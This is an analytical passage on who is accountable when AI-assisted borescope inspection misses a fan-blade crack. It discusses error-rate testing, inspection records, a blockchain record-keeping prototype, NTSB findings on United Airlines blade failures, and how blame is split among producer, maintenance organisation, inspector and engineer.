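Automatic clearance fits neither arrangement because nobody accepts or judges the individual result. Tan allows software to admit results by itself if a statistical test has established its error rate among the results it admits. To show with 95% confidence that this rate is at most 1%, the organisation would need to check about 300 admitted results and find no errors.

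That measure would mislead an airline looking for rare cracks. If one blade in 1,000 is cracked, software that passed every blade without checking it would be right 99.9% of the time. Demonstrating the tool's hypothetical rate of one cracked blade in every 20,000 it passes would take about 60,000 correct passes in a row. The producer's statement above therefore gives the share of cracks found, which a test on blades known to be cracked can measure with far fewer samples.

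### What a usable record holds

For each blade, someone who was never in the hangar should be able to find:

- the original images, without the tool's boxes, including frames that the software discarded
- the software version, the score threshold and the revision of the damage limits
- the tool's full output, including suspected defects that scored below the threshold
- what the inspector's screen displayed, in what order, and whether they saw the tool's result before looking for themselves
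- how long each image was open
- what the inspector and the engineer decided, and their reasons for any disagreement with the tool.

An investigator could then tell whether the crack scored 0.42, below the 0.50 threshold, or never appeared in a usable frame. Viewing time is weaker evidence, since an inspector can leave an image open while looking elsewhere. But if 80 images were open for a total of 40 seconds, nobody searched them carefully.

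If inspectors must give reasons only when they disagree with the tool, overruling it takes more work than following it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement too, and auditing a sample of agreements to catch rubber-stamping. An inspector who had to justify 80 agreements per stage would probably paste the same sentence each time, so hangar managers might ask for reasons for only a random few.

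The software should save all this as the work happens. If an engineer writes down their reasons only after a blade has broken, they already know which blade failed, so their account will be less convincing even if it is honest.

Inspection records also have to be kept long enough. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes software that finds gaps in a company's compliance with the EU AI Act, and the software checks logs against the Act's six-month minimum retention period. That minimum doesn't apply to an ordinary inspection tool and would be far too short for engine blades. After a fan blade broke on United Airlines Flight 328 in February 2021, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) needed much older images. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the last inspection that could have caught the crack was in 2016, and the images from it still existed.

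### A blockchain for blade inspections

Participants could still argue about whether someone had altered the record. *BladeChain* (Hafez, Ouda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a blockchain, a shared ledger in which each new block of entries contains a code calculated from the block before it. Changing an old entry changes the code calculated from its block, so the later blocks no longer match. The engine manufacturer, the airline, the maintenance organisation and the regulator each hold a copy, and at least three of the four must endorse every entry.

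An inspection works roughly like this:

1. A technician uploads an image of the blade.
2. The AI model returns any defects it has found, with their positions and confidence scores.
3. The system stores the image outside the ledger and calculates a code from it, called a hash. Even a small change to the image would produce a different hash.
4. The system writes the defects, the hash, the model's name and version, and the technician's identity to the ledger once enough organisations have endorsed the entry.
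5. The technician receives the result.

The ledger also counts each blade's flight hours and marks the blade as due for inspection when it reaches a limit.

Hafez and colleagues tested a prototype on one computer with simulated workloads of 10, 50 and 100 blades, each going through two rounds of flights and inspections. The 100-blade run took over two and a half hours, compared with 92 seconds on an ordinary database. However, a delay of two seconds per entry hardly matters when inspections are months apart. When the researchers altered a stored image, the system detected the mismatch in every trial, in about 18 milliseconds on average.

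These results concern record-keeping. The AI model was trained on computer-generated images of blades, and Hafez and colleagues report no rate of missed defects. All four "organisations" ran on the same machine, so the test couldn't show whether real companies would agree to share their records. The design also assumes that most endorsing organisations are honest.

Recording the model's version has the clearest safety benefit. If the producer discovers that version 4.2 is poor at finding root cracks, airlines can look up every blade inspected with that version and have people examine the saved images before another blade breaks.

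The ledger records much less about the people. It has fields for the inspector's identity and optional notes, but none for the score threshold, the inspector's display, the time spent or the reasons for a disagreement. The system also enters the AI's result under the technician's name before the technician receives it. A separate approval returns the blade to service, but the inspection entry alone doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the result. A maintenance organisation could add the missing fields and have the inspector respond before the entry becomes final, using either the ledger or an ordinary database.

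### Why a tamper-proof record doesn't settle fault

A blockchain proves only that nobody changed an entry after the system saved it. If the inspector falsely enters "all roots viewed", the blockchain will preserve the false statement. A truthful record can also draw attention to the wrong person.

In February 2018, a fan blade broke on a United Airlines Boeing 777 flying to Honolulu. Nobody was injured. Pratt & Whitney, the engine's manufacturer, had inspected the hollow blade without AI, using sound to make the two sides of any crack rub together and give off heat that a sensor can detect. The NTSB's *Aviation Incident Final Report* (2021) describes a small heat signal at the crack's location in 2010 and a larger one in 2015. Both times, inspectors thought the cause was a flaw in the paint used for the test, and the 2015 record contains the word "paint".

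The NTSB put the probable cause on Pratt & Whitney's decision to keep classifying the method as a new and emerging technology more than a decade after introducing it, though that record alone makes the 2015 inspector look at fault. The classification had allowed the company to do without a formal training and certification programme. The inspectors had received about 40 hours of training on the job, whereas certification in ultrasonic inspection required 40 hours in a classroom and 1,600 hours of practice. The company offered a course but kept both inspectors at work to clear a backlog of blades. Its engineers also did not tell them whether the blades they rejected were really cracked.

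To judge fault, someone has to compare what people did with what they should have done and were able to do. This takes evidence about training, workload and management, which a blade-by-blade log would not contain, however secure it was.

Missing entries are also hard to interpret. The blade from Flight 328 should have had a second inspection or a team review in 2016, but the NTSB found no record of either. Perhaps nobody did one, or somebody did and didn't record it. With a complete log, investigators could have told which happened, but not whether the inspector, a supervisor or the procedure was to blame. The manufacturer's schedule also contributed, since the blade broke after 2,979 flights and its next inspection wasn't due until 6,500.

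Saved images don't guarantee a better second reading either. After the 2018 failure, reviewers looked again at the 2016 data for the Flight 328 blade and still didn't recognise the signals as a warning.

### Rolls-Royce's answers about its borescope

A company can also name the people accountable for a tool before anything goes wrong. This is an explicit item in the Aletheia Framework, Rolls-Royce's ethics checklist for AI projects. Rolls-Royce has published its answers for the Intelligent Borescope.

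One item requires a clear statement of "ultimate accountability" and an identified business owner. Rolls-Royce answers that the inspector reviews, adjusts and approves the features the AI detects, and makes the final decision on the engine. This describes the inspector's job but does not identify a business owner within the company who is accountable for the tool. The inspector may work for another company.

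Under another item, the algorithm's developer and tester share accountability for it and are asked to explain why they have confidence in their parts of the system. Rolls-Royce replies that the evidence is in its internal documents. Those documents may also name an owner, but an outside inspector or engineer can't see them.

The assessment is better on records and warnings. The software's log distinguishes the points it detected automatically from those a person adjusted. The software also warns the user if there are fewer checks than components, which could reveal a skipped blade in a set of 80. Rolls-Royce also requires two operators to cross-check the process. However, in response to the checklist question on how the tool's insight compares with a human's, the assessment reports a saving of more than 75% in processing time. A manager deciding whether to rely on the tool would also need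 to know how many defects the tool and a human each miss.

Rolls-Royce has asked who is responsible. But in TCS research reported by Manufacturing Today (2026), 44% of manufacturing companies said there was no clear owner when an AI system makes an incorrect decision.

### How this could shift blame back to the engineer

The main objection to split statements and detailed records is that they could make the engineer easier to blame. The producer's lawyers could point to the disclosed 5% miss rate, and the organisation's lawyers to the training record. The log would show that the engineer had spent only nine minutes on the images. Even if each document were accurate, together they could make the engineer what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

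In *AI Trustworthiness in MRO Software* (maintenance, repair and overhaul), the software vendor Ramco discusses EASA's proposed framework for AI. Ramco gives a hypothetical example in which an engineer follows an AI recommendation about what work to do, and the engine later needs an unplanned workshop visit. It writes that the engineer "must be able to prove" that the system had disclosed its limits and confidence, and that the engineer had "reviewed and understood them before acting".

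Ramco's advice would in effect reverse the usual burden of proof in an English negligence claim. The engineer would have to show that they had been careful, using a log that the vendor designed and the employer probably controls. An employer might respond by having engineers tick a box saying "I have read and understood the tool's limitations", which would protect both companies without helping the engineer find cracks.

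Ramco also wants vendors to document where their models perform poorly and keep monitoring them. It recognises that people may follow recommendations blindly because they lack the information or authority to question them. But if an engineer lacks that authority, proof that they understood the model's limits makes their position worse, since it shows they knew about a danger they couldn't do anything about.

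The engineer needs real authority to reject the AI's advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from air traffic control in which the person overseeing an AI system can change or override its advice, ask someone else to verify it, switch off some of the system's functions, or call for technical support. A certifying engineer could have similar powers to order a full reading of the video, get a second opinion or suspend the tool on that engine type. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that people should be able to override the system without harming their careers. Just-culture rules could include that protection, and an indemnity could cover the engineer's legal defence.

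Authority is of little use to an engineer who doesn't have time to exercise it. In Aust and Pons's experiment, people took about 21 seconds to judge a borescope image. At that speed, an engineer could judge one image each of 28 blades in ten minutes, but would need 28 minutes for all 80. If the organisation allows only ten minutes, it should say in its own statement that it does not expect the engineer to search every blade.

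The log should therefore cover managers as well. If it shows that the engineer took nine minutes, it should also show that the schedule allowed ten, who set that limit, and what happened the last time someone asked for longer. The engineer should be able to keep a copy. It would also help to count how often people across the organisation refuse or delay a release because of concerns about the tool. If nobody has done so in several years, the tool may be excellent, or people may have learned that refusing isn't really an option.

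Splitting the statements also risks what Tan calls "review narrowing". A person who has to check only what the software doesn't cover may leave a gap between the two. If the producer excludes "the root" and the inspector searches only the lowest centimetre of the blade, nobody may be responsible for a crack slightly higher up. One person at the maintenance organisation should be responsible for checking that the statements together cover the whole inspection, and sign for that too.

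### Who answers for each error in the missed-crack case

The table assumes the parties had adopted the split sign-off. "Attests" means the party's statement covers the point. "Answers" means the party must explain the error, but not necessarily that it deserves blame or must pay.

| Possible error | Who could have prevented it | Who attests | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The inspection interval was too long for this kind of crack | Engine manufacturer, or the airline if it extended the interval | Engine manufacturer, through its manual | Whoever set the interval |
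| The training images contained too few cracks like this one | Producer | Producer, through its test results and exclusions | Producer |
| The score threshold was too high | Producer, or whoever changed the setting | Producer for the tested value, maintenance organisation for the value in use | Whoever chose the value in use |
| The software held outdated damage limits | Whoever had the job of updating them | Maintenance organisation | Maintenance organisation, and the producer if it had promised updates |
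| The camera position differed from the one tested | Maintenance organisation or inspector | Maintenance organisation | The organisation if its procedure was wrong, the inspector if they departed from it |
| No usable image showed the crack | Inspector, or the producer by adding a warning | Inspector | The inspector if they could have noticed, the producer if the tool hid the gap |
| The crack was among the 5% that the tool misses, and the procedure let the tool clear blades alone | The manager who approved the procedure | Maintenance organisation | That manager |
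| The inspector copied the result although the procedure required them to watch the video | Inspector, and any manager who knew of the habit | Inspector | Both |
| The engineer skipped a required check | Engineer, or the organisation by allowing more time | Certifying engineer | The engineer, and the accountable manager if the time was too short |
| The crack was too faint for any careful person or available tool to see in the video | Perhaps nobody, unless another inspection method would have found it | Nobody can attest that such a crack is absent | Engine manufacturer, for its choice of method |
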